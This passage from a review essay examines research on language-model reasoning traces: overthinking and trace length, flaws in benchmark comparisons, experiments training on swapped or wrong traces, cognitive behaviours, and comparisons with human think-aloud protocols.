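The survey has no table of results for fact-finding because most of these methods haven't been tested on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues provide one comparison from their work on planning. They trained a version of their model to write complete programs, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. This version did best on SVAMP's simple word problems, but it did worse than the model with plain training on MuSiQue and on MATH, a set of competition problems. An interpreter avoids arithmetic mistakes, but it can't correct a program based on a misreading of the question.

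Some developers reward a model simply for using tools instead of relying on what it already knows. This may well improve its answers, but it encourages the model to call a tool whether or not it knows the answer, whereas a person usually looks something up after noticing that they don't know it.

### Overthinking

A model overthinks when it writes more than a problem needs, for example by checking 36 + 59 = 95 three times. Training for speed removes such checks, some of which catch errors, so this training conflicts with training for reflection.

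L1 illustrates the conflict with measurements, since one model can write both short and long traces on request. Words for self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token outputs. Accuracy on mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of trace length, so going from 500 to 1,000 tokens helped about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, with a quarter of the added tokens. Extra length made less difference on MMLU, a broad test that depends more on knowledge. These results don't show that the additional checking caused the higher accuracy, because longer traces also had more room for other reasoning steps.

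By 2026, long traces were standard in commercial models, and companies charged by the token. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that force a model to be brief. On problems where GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, normally wrote more than 10,000 tokens, two such methods lowered its accuracy, which suggests that much of the length was useful.

Their own method shortens traces by giving the model advice. Another model first turns 93,000 solved problems into short cards listing what to try and what to avoid. For each new problem, the software adds the most relevant card to the prompt. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't fine-tuning, but its results give some idea of how much text a model can do without. On a separate set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 93.7% both with and without a card, and the card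 reduced its average output from 1,257 to 976 tokens (22.4%). Doubao Seed-1.8 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, wrote 59.1% fewer tokens and lost only 0.2 points.

A student who gets the hint "use the chain rule" will finish sooner, but that doesn't mean the time she would have spent finding the rule herself was wasted. Likewise, the tokens saved by using the cards don't show that at least a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was wasted. The cards can also lower accuracy. With only 2,500 of them to choose from, GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.2% on a 500-question sample, compared with 90.6% without any. On competition problems with cards from a different source, the saving in tokens fell to 8.1%.

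An experiment shows that a trace is too long only if the same model reaches the same answer with less text and no extra information. L1-Max comes closer to meeting this condition. It often did better than L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens, which suggests that L1-Exact padded its traces on easier problems to reach the requested length.

### Why the survey's tables can't rank the methods

Chen and colleagues give a table of scores for each ability except fact-finding. They intend the tables to show which base models researchers use and to help researchers choose baselines. A reader might also use them to decide which method is best. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, for example, the tables list 59.5% for CodePlan (planning), 59.2% for RISE (reflection) and 84.1% for Math-Shepherd, which scores reasoning steps by how often they lead to the right answer. By these scores, planning and reflection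 look equally good, and rewarding steps looks far better.

These numbers don't support that conclusion. CodePlan's model was trained on general questions from the web, and its plain-training baseline was 54.1%. RISE allows several attempts, and the table doesn't show whether a program with access to the answer key decided when to stop. Math-Shepherd was designed specifically for mathematics. The table gives no baseline for any of the three, so a reader can't tell how much of each score comes from the method.

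Changing the base model can raise a benchmark score far more than any method described here. The search method DIVERSE scores 51 points higher on GSM8K with code-davinci-002 (82.3%) than with an earlier version of GPT-3 from the same company (30.9%).

Scores also depend on the number of attempts per question. When Puerto and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on single traces, it scored 42.5% on GSM8K with one attempt and 50.3% with a majority vote over four. The extra attempts added nearly eight points, while DCoT training added less than two. The survey also lists a score of 92.7% for SSA, a method in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model reads several sampled solutions and combines them into one answer. That score depends on how many solutions the model received and which model wrote them, but the table gives neither.

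Tests with the same name can also differ. CodePlan's scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, come from a version in which the researchers supplied the right passages, which is easier than having the model find them. DCoT's 66.0% for Llama-2-70B on GSM8K comes from 100 development-set questions, but its scores for the smaller Llama models come from the full test set. The survey names L1's base model as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR, a version of that model already trained further with reinforcement learning.

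Two methods for switching between short and long reasoning can be compared somewhat more fairly, because the survey lists them with the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. ThinkSwitcher scores 84.7% on GSM8K with 2,114 tokens, and AdaptThink scores 83.1% with 480. On AIME, AdaptThink leads by 31.0% to 23.3% and again uses fewer tokens. These results favour AdaptThink, but one year's AIME has only 30 problems, so its lead there amounts to about two problems. The problems also change every year, and the table doesn't give the year.

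Scores on some of the benchmarks are already so high that they leave little room for improvement. The survey includes a score of 96.4% on GSM8K for a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024. Zhao and colleagues (2026) used newer tests such as AIME 2026, but even on their main set of mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.8% without their method.

Better tables would give each method's gain over a matched baseline and the number of attempts and tokens it used. They would help developers choose between methods, but they couldn't show whether a method works the way human planning or reflection does. CodePlan's gain of 5.4 points on GSM8K, to 59.5%, is good evidence that training on plans helps Mistral-7B, but several explanations fit that result. The model might refer back to its plan at each step, as a person does with an outline. It might also benefit from writing more before it answers,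 which the plain-training baseline doesn't rule out. English plans also add text and helped less, so length probably isn't the whole explanation, but the rest could come from code being easier to predict.

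## Training experiments that change what the traces say

When a model improves after training on traces, its score doesn't show which property of the traces helped. To find out, researchers keep the training questions and answers the same, change the traces, and compare the resulting models. For the pen problem, the models might learn to write any of these before the answer, 75:

| Version | Text before the answer |
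|---|---|
| Answer only | None |
| Correct trace | 36 + 59 = 95. 95 − 20 = 75. |
| Incorrect trace | 36 + 59 = 85. 85 − 20 = 65. |
| Swapped trace, from another problem | 12 + 30 = 42. 42 − 8 = 34. |
| Placeholder | . . . . . . . . . . |

If training on traces swapped in from other problems helps as much as training on correct traces, the benefit can't depend on the trace being about the problem. The comparison also needs a model trained on answers alone, because if correct traces don't improve on that model, there is no benefit that wrong traces could remove.

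### Traces from the wrong maze

It's hard to check a trace in ordinary language automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, with traces from A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps taken from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and two from the goal, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3, while (0, 3) scores 1 + 4 = 5. A* takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it, adds its neighbours to the open list, and repeats this until it closes the goal. The trace records each operation, so adding (1, 4) appears as "create 1 4 c1 c2".

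A checking program replays the trace and marks it invalid if any operation breaks the rules, for example by entering a wall. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the model's answer.

The researchers used the design of a small Qwen model but started from random weights, so their models had no prior training on ordinary text. They trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct A* traces. They trained another on the same mazes with the traces shuffled, so each maze came with the trace of a search through a different maze, followed by its own correct path. They trained a third only on the paths.

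The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved. The figures in parentheses are the percentage of those solutions that followed a valid trace. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves, and Searchformer-style mazes have randomly placed walls.

| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson, no traces | Trained on Wilson, correct traces | Trained on Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on Searchformer-style, correct traces | Trained on Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
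|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

Training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. The model trained on swapped traces usually wrote a search that began from the wrong cell, so those traces can't describe how it found the path. This is strong evidence that a trace can greatly improve a model's accuracy without being faithful.

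It is less clear why irrelevant traces help. The extra runs of the network may let the model work on the real maze internally while it writes about a different one. The traces may also teach it general facts about grids, such as which cells are next to each other. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize consistency among the training traces. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, they swapped only some of the traces, and accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With all of them swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces. A model trained on a mixture has no basis for predicting which kind of trace should follow a new maze, which might explain its lower accuracy.

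Valmeekam and colleagues make a weaker argument in the same paper about the models trained on correct traces. They say that if validity reliably predicted correct answers, every correct path would follow a valid trace, but that standard is too strict. Over all five test sets, about 95% of the Wilson model's correct paths followed valid traces. According to the paper's breakdown of errors, at most about 3% of its wrong paths did. Part of this difference is automatic, because the checker rejects traces that disagree with the final path, but even without that rule, the figure for wrong paths stays below 20%. Validity and accuracy were therefore closely related in this model, although the swapped model shows that high accuracy doesn't require validity.

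The relationship between valid traces and correct paths weakened on harder mazes. Another model learned from traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths followed valid traces, compared with 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Its accuracy also fell, from 67.8% to 16.2%. A program running A* would still produce valid traces and correct paths on longer searches, so the model had probably learned something less general than the algorithm.

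Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further using reinforcement learning with GRPO. On the kind of maze each had trained on, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the Wilson model with correct traces, and from 56.2% to 89.1% for the Searchformer-style one. Trace validity rose by about a point to 98.2% in the Wilson model but fell from 81.1% to 43.4% in the other. The swapped models' accuracy rose to 99.5% and 98.5%, although they wrote no valid traces. We'd expect these results from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the path is right and not on whether the search steps are legal.

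### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on models already trained on ordinary text. One of their datasets, CoTemp QA, contains questions such as which employer a man worked for while he was also at a certain university. A correct trace gives the type of time relation and quotes the relevant fact, and an incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and the wrong fact. Both kinds of trace are followed by the correct answer. The other datasets were MARCO, which contains real search queries, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

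| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

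Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't necessarily improve final answers, and the table supports that. It provides much less evidence about why traces help when they do, because correct traces clearly beat answers alone in only one row, Qwen on MARCO. In that row, incorrect traces gave most of the benefit, but correct ones still scored six points higher.

On CoTemp QA, models trained on incorrect traces still picked out the relevant fact in 57 to 75% of their own traces. Either the training traces were often partly right or the scoring was lenient, so this comparison is less clean than the one with swapped mazes.

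### Traces for training and traces for readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) also asked whether the traces that train models best are the ones people can follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, they compared four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA. The first was DeepSeek-R1's own traces, kept only where R1 had answered correctly. The second and third were summaries of under 100 words and after-the-fact explanations, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made from the R1 traces. The fourth was the short correct traces, made by a program.

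They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B. The short correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

They also recruited 100 people in four groups of 25, and each group rated five examples of one kind of trace. (The paper's introduction mentions 125 people in five groups, but its abstract, methods and appendix describe 100.) Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a high score for mental demand is bad.

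| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Helped me understand the model's conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short correct traces | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of 25 people's ratings could hardly be 3.46. Either way, the R1 traces were clearly the hardest to read. This is a problem for a developer who wants one text to serve both purposes, and Bhambri and colleagues sensibly recommend producing separate explanations for users.

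The experiment doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace good for training. R1's traces are also much longer and contain more intermediate work than two-sentence traces that name a relation and a fact. To separate the effect of readability from that of length, researchers would need long traces that people find easy to follow. The ratings record what people felt they understood, which a comprehension test might not confirm. The study's "faithfulness" heading covers whether a trace has gaps or conflicts with the given facts, which is closer to validity.

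### Habits that help a model learn

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that the content of the text before the answer matters, although the maze results, from a different setting, could suggest that any text will do. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

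The researchers suspected that the difference came from four behaviours, which Qwen already showed more often before this training. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, they might look like this:

- **Backward chaining:** "32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from the other three numbers."
- **Setting a subgoal:** "First, I'll try to make 8."
- **Backtracking:** "30 + 4 = 34, but I can't make 2 from 25 and 3, so I'll try something else."
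- **Verification:** "30 − 25 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, so this works."

To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen combinations of the behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama on a small set of these traces and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When they instead fine-tuned Llama on empty traces, or on placeholder tokens of the same length as the full traces, its score stayed at around 30 to 35%, so extra tokens alone were not enough.

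Traces with all four behaviours but wrong final solutions worked as well as traces with correct solutions. This differs from the maze result because a failed Countdown attempt still concerns the right problem, while a swapped maze trace is unrelated to its maze. The failed attempt uses the given numbers, and many of its sums and checks can be correct even if it never reaches 32. Gandhi and colleagues show that a model can learn useful habits from unsuccessful attempts, but not that the content of a trace is irrelevant.

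The two experiments also differed in whether the model had to find solutions itself. The training data gave the maze models the correct path for every maze. In Countdown, reinforcement learning could only strengthen solutions that the model found, so trying several options and checking them directly helped. A model that wrote only placeholders did not do this in its trace, so training had no such behaviour to strengthen.

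Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with more varied material. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four behaviours and others that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model then rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format. After further training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning on Countdown. Training on the same amount of the second set helped little. This makes it less likely that the earlier improvement came only from seeing Countdown examples.

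The four behaviours resemble those of people solving hard problems, but the researchers identified them by having a language model classify the text. Later in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so it could still search without some of the human-sounding language. When all four behaviours were present at the start, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. It kept the behaviours that were useful for Countdown, and other tasks may favour different ones.

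Dacheng Li and colleagues argued in another 2025 paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, that the structure of training traces matters and their content does not. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe the main evidence in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Smaller models trained on mathematics and coding traces improved considerably over their base models, even when most of the mathematical operations in the traces were wrong. This fits with Gandhi and colleagues' finding about wrong solutions. A trace with many wrong calculations can still show when to break up a problem, check a result or start again.

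### The argument against "thinking"

Kambhampati and colleagues think researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They work in the same group as the researchers who ran the maze and question-answering experiments, so those experiments aren't independent support for their position. They argue that human text contains many examples of people working through problems, so a model can imitate the style of that work without using the words for the same purpose, and that training that rewards only the final answer doesn't correct this. They also point to the swapped mazes, which show that a trace can improve answers even when its apparent meaning is irrelevant.

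Kambhampati and colleagues give DeepSeek's "aha moment" as an example. When a person says "aha", they may be reporting a sudden change in their thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state to report, and that writing "aha" changes its next run only by adding one token to the input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as proof of insight. But writing "95" in the pen problem also adds only one token, and the model may need that token for the subtraction, so we can't tell from this argument which tokens a model uses.

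They also think the word "thinking" is harmful. In a study they describe, showing people a trace or its summary made them more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They add that making traces readable for people can reduce accuracy, and cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Its AIME score dropped after fine-tuning on the rewritten traces but recovered with further training. They advise checking the solution itself instead of trusting a plausible trace.

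As an alternative, they suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, a useful addition PA satisfies

P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T)

PA can meet this condition without making sense to a person, which is a useful reminder. But every useful trace meets it, including one in which each step is valid and the model relies on all of them, so we can't use the condition to determine whether a particular trace is reasoning.

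The paper's position is more moderate than its title. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces can have a meaning people understand, and they don't object to studying how traces help the model internally. They leave aside whether a trace is human-like and argue that it doesn't have to lead logically to the answer. The maze experiments support this claim well, but they don't show that large models' traces usually fail to lead logically to their answers.

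### Small maze solvers and large language models

The main reason for caution about the maze experiments is that the models were trained only on mazes. Ordinary text contains many arguments and calculations in which each line bears on the next, so a model trained on it may have learned to use such steps. Training only on swapped traces gives a model no reason to learn this.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces in structured English. The percentages of mazes solved were:

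| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They call these results largely consistent with their main findings, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained one. But training on answers alone did at least as well on every kind of maze except the last, where both versions failed almost completely. Correct traces, by contrast, raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points over answers alone, and every correct path there followed a valid trace. So the advantage of irrelevant traces didn't carry over to this pretrained model.

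These results come from only one model on one task, and Valmeekam and colleagues call them preliminary. They suggest that Qwen may already have been trained on maze problems, which would explain why training on answers alone was enough for the easier ones. Correct traces weren't always best, since the answer-only version scored highest on drunkard's-walk mazes.

Validity is also a demanding standard, because a single wrong operation makes a whole A* trace invalid, even if the rest of the search was sound and the model used it. People's rough work often contains mistakes and abandoned attempts, but it can still help them reach the right answer.

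The swapped experiment compares two separately trained models. One can solve mazes without a relevant trace, but the other may still depend on the relevant trace it has learned to write, just as someone who can add 36 and 59 in their head may still rely on paper when they have it. To find out what a particular model relies on, researchers have to alter that model's trace after training and see whether its answer changes.

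## Model traces compared with people thinking aloud

Training experiments compare models with other models, so researchers who want to know whether a trace resembles human reasoning also need a record of people working on the same problems. The usual record is a think-aloud protocol, like the ones Newell and Simon collected. Li and colleagues collected 1,346 think-aloud protocols and about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They labelled both with the same 28 "cognitive elements", drawn from research on human thinking.

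### Four groups of elements

Their running example is a child building with LEGO. The table pairs one element from each group with an invented remark the child might make.

| Group | What it covers | Example element | What the child might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants (4 elements) | Properties that good reasoning keeps throughout | Logical coherence | "The long brick is in this wing, so it can't go in the other one." |
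| Metacognitive controls (5) | Monitoring and steering one's own thinking | Self-awareness | "I don't know how to make a hinge." |
| Representations (7) | Ways of organizing knowledge and steps | Hierarchical organization | "The ship has two wings, and each wing has an engine." |
| Operations (12) | Moves that build, check or change a solution | Backward chaining | "The wings have to stay up, so what could hold them?" |

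The operations include backward chaining, verification and backtracking, three of the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama before its reinforcement learning.

Most of the 192,000 traces have no human counterpart. Sixteen text models each answered about 10,600 questions from existing collections. Another 18,000 traces come from a dataset of image problems, and some of those are templates that models polished rather than their own attempts. For the comparison with people, Li and colleagues wrote 30 new problems. Ten are story problems, which set a calculation in a short narrative. Ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses with several interested parties and unclear goals. The 1,346 usable recordings came from 236 people recruited online. Fifteen models wrote one trace per problem, so the comparison includes only 450 model traces.

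### Labels from GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marked the passages that showed each element and scored the element 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. To develop the model's instructions, two people first scored a pilot set of recordings. The researchers then revised the instructions over several rounds while the same two people reviewed GPT-4.1's labels.

Li and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4.1's final labels agreed with a person's. Their only agreement figure, 0.593 on a scale where 1 is perfect, comes from a different task, in which two people and GPT-4.1 rated the elements that research papers deal with. That figure is for the average of the three ratings. The standard formula gives 0.593 / (3 − 2 × 0.593) ≈ 0.33 for a single rater, and GPT-4.1 rated most of the papers alone. If the labels on traces are about as noisy, averages over hundreds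 of traces can still be informative, but the label on any one passage is unreliable.

Results were better on a narrower task. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) used language models to code nearly 5,000 recordings of people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers to make 24. The models turned each recording into a map of the moves the player tried, and they agreed with human coders almost as well as human coders agreed with each other. However, a move such as 8 × 3 is much easier to identify than a category such as "conceptual processing".

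Longer traces also contain more of everything. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each score s for the number of words w in the trace:

s′ = s × log 368 / log w

Here 368 is the median length of all the traces in words. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 for a model trace of median length (475 words) and 2.04 for a human trace of median length (326 words).

### Metacognition

After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces than in people's. People leave well-practised steps unsaid, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, nearly every element on the list appears in the models' traces.

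In an earlier version of the paper, with only 54 human recordings, Li and colleagues reported that people showed more abstraction and conceptual processing than models. In the current version, models score higher on both (0.79 against 0.49 for abstraction, and 0.99 against 0.58 for conceptual processing). Li and colleagues had also criticized models for using a narrower range of elements on open-ended problems, but in the current version people narrow their range by 41% and models by 26%. The problems and the number of recordings both changed between versions, so it's hard to say what caused the reversals, but they are a reason to treat small differences in these scores with caution.

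The two elements that were noticeably more common in human traces are both metacognitive controls. They are context awareness (0.62 against 0.51) and self-awareness (0.86 against 0.80). The second gap is not only small but depends on who got the answer right:

| Average score, 0 to 2 | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
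| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Network organization | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Among correct traces, models show slightly more self-awareness than people. Only 38% of the human answers were correct, compared with about 80% of the models' answers (inferred from their averages), so the overall human figure mostly describes people who got the problem wrong.

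A clearer difference appears when the problems become more open-ended. This is how the scores change from story problems to case analyses:

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, while models monitor themselves where an answer can be recomputed. They link this to training on verifiable rewards, which is plausible because such training rarely includes problems without a known solution, but the study didn't test the link by varying the training. Arithmetic also gives any writer something obvious to recheck. Over all three kinds of problem, the models still verified more than people did (0.67 against 0.41).

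One of the diagnosis problems shows that these labels can be unreliable. It tells the reader that "you" feel disconnected from a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant and Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, both blamed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant also said that slow replies hurt because timely texting was important to them. This remark was labeled "self-awareness", although the paper defines self-awareness as assessing one's own knowledge, abilities and chances of solving the task. The participant was instead imagining having this friend, whereas Olmo wrote about "the situation the user described".

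### Wrong answers that still hang together

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually less coherent, averaging a score of 1.02 instead of 1.81. The models' score fell by less than 0.2. Metacognitive controls made up 25% of the labelled elements, by score, in incorrect human traces, compared with 17% in correct ones. This was mostly self-awareness, such as "I am not good at this type of problems."

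Li and colleagues suggest that a person's words follow their thinking, so their speech becomes incoherent when their thinking does, while a language model writes locally consistent text whether or not the solution is working. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers gave a model what a real learner had just said while using tutoring software and asked it to produce the learner's next remark. The paper's subtitle describes the results as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident", although the model's task was to sound like a learner.

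Some of the human drop in coherence may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1 scored both the correctness of each answer and the coherence of each trace, and for people it based both scores on one spoken transcript. Someone who mumbled an incomplete thought and gave up would score badly on both. A reasoning model normally writes a cleaned-up answer after its trace.

Compared with correct traces, incorrect model traces contained less verification and more network organization (linking ideas in several directions). The models' case analyses differed from their story problems in the same way. If models failed more often on case analyses, the lack of verification might reflect the type of problem rather than explain the errors. At 80% accuracy, there are also only about 90 incorrect model traces to analyze.

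The finding about coherence is better supported, because it also appears within a single kind of problem. On case analyses, logical coherence was clearly present in 99% of model traces and 54% of human ones, but it was noticeably related to success only in people. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about the quality of a model's case analysis from its coherence.

### Starting before representing the problem

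Li and colleagues also looked at the order of the elements. They measured how strongly an element e goes with correct answers by normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[ P(e, correct) / (P(e) × P(correct)) ] / −log P(e, correct)

NPMI is 0 if the element and success are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose 60 of 100 traces are correct, 40 contain selective attention (picking out the relevant details), and 36 are correct and contain it. The ratio in the square brackets is 0.36 / (0.40 × 0.60) = 1.5, which gives an NPMI of 0.40.

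For each kind of problem, the researchers built a "successful topology", a sequence of seven elements. The sequence starts with the highest-scoring element among those that open successful traces, then repeatedly follows the highest-scoring link to another element. The researchers compared this topology with the typical topology of the models' traces.

On algorithmic problems (those with a fixed procedure) and on diagnosis problems, the successful topology began with selective attention, while the typical one began with forward chaining, working from the given facts towards an answer. On the pen problem, a model that starts with forward chaining would write "36 + 59 = 95" before noting that the question is about pens of either colour. Li and colleagues conclude that models most often start building a solution before they have represented the problem. They compare this with research on physics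 students, in which experts first identify the principles a problem depends on, while novices go by its surface features.

Forward chaining was the most common first element, but it came first in only 36% of the algorithmic traces and 45% of the diagnosis traces. An element that appears in nearly every trace also can't have a high NPMI. If 99 of 100 traces contain an element and 60 of the 100 are correct, its NPMI can't exceed 0.02, so a sequence built from the highest scores will tend to begin with a rarer element. And an element associated with success doesn't necessarily cause it. Backtracking is associated with failure on algorithmic problems (−0.173), presumably because models backtrack when a problem is hard.

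This finding is more about how successful model traces differ from typical ones than about how models differ from people. On the 30 shared problems, the successful topologies of people and models had five of their seven elements in common. Even in the typical topologies for case analyses, selective attention was among the first three elements for both groups.

### Guidance from successful traces

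If models have useful elements but start in the wrong place, telling them where to start should help. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful topology for each kind of problem into written instructions, which they put before the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 kinds. Each model had previously got half of its problems right, so the test could detect harm as well as benefit.

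The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The ill-structured problems are case analyses, design tasks and dilemmas, in which no solution can satisfy every side.

| Problems | Five strongest models | Five in the middle | Five weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | +5.3 | +1.0 | −3.6 |
| Well-structured | +5.9 | +4.7 | −2.7 |
| Ill-structured | +9.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Dilemmas only | +18.8 | +8.0 | +3.2 |

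For the strongest models, overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3%, although it fell by 4 points on logic puzzles. The small DeepScaleR model lost 13.1 points overall. Li and colleagues think small models can't follow a plan in several phases while solving a problem, because following the plan is itself demanding.

The researchers take the gains as evidence that capable models possess elements they don't use naturally. This seems partly right, because the guidance didn't change any parameters, so the strongest models could already follow it. It also fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, since training on checkable answers gives models little practice with dilemmas. But the researchers identified the kind of problem and chose the strategy. A person has to do that too to solve a dilemma well, and it is one of the metacognitive controls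 on the list. So the models can carry out a suitable strategy when given one, but may still lack the ability to choose it.

It is also unclear what produced the gains, because the prompts were compared only with no guidance. The prompt for dilemmas is 1,215 words long and contains much ordinary good advice, such as identifying who is affected and which consequences are irreversible. The same advice in a different order might have helped just as much. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against a reference answer, and on dilemmas it may have scored an answer higher just for covering more considerations. Such a bias would be more likely to affect the 18.8-point gain on dilemmas than the gain on well-structured problems.

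### Schoenfeld's episodes

Another scheme for labelling traces comes from mathematics education. Alan Schoenfeld recorded hundreds of hours of students thinking aloud while they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided their work into six kinds of episode: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. On the pen problem, "I'll add the pens, then take away the ones sold" would be Plan, "36 + 59 = 95" would be Implement, and "75 + 20 = 95, so that's right" would be Verify. In Schoenfeld's theory, expert performance depends less on how much mathematics people know than on how they plan, monitor and evaluate their use of it.

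Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied seven such labels to thousands of sentences and paragraphs from one model's solutions to mathematics problems in a single dataset. They also published their annotation guidebooks so that others can check or repeat the labelling. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) automated sentence-by-sentence labelling and used it to compare how different models move from one kind of episode to another.

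These labels can show how a training method changes a trace. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method that makes traces shorter. The researchers trained a classifier on 102,000 labelled sentences from 15 models, this time with eight categories, and measured the share of each trace's tokens in each category. The shares hardly changed after fine-tuning, so the method had shortened exploring, calculating and checking in about the same proportion. This would reassure a developer worried that training for speed would mainly remove the checks, and accuracy scores alone couldn't have shown it.

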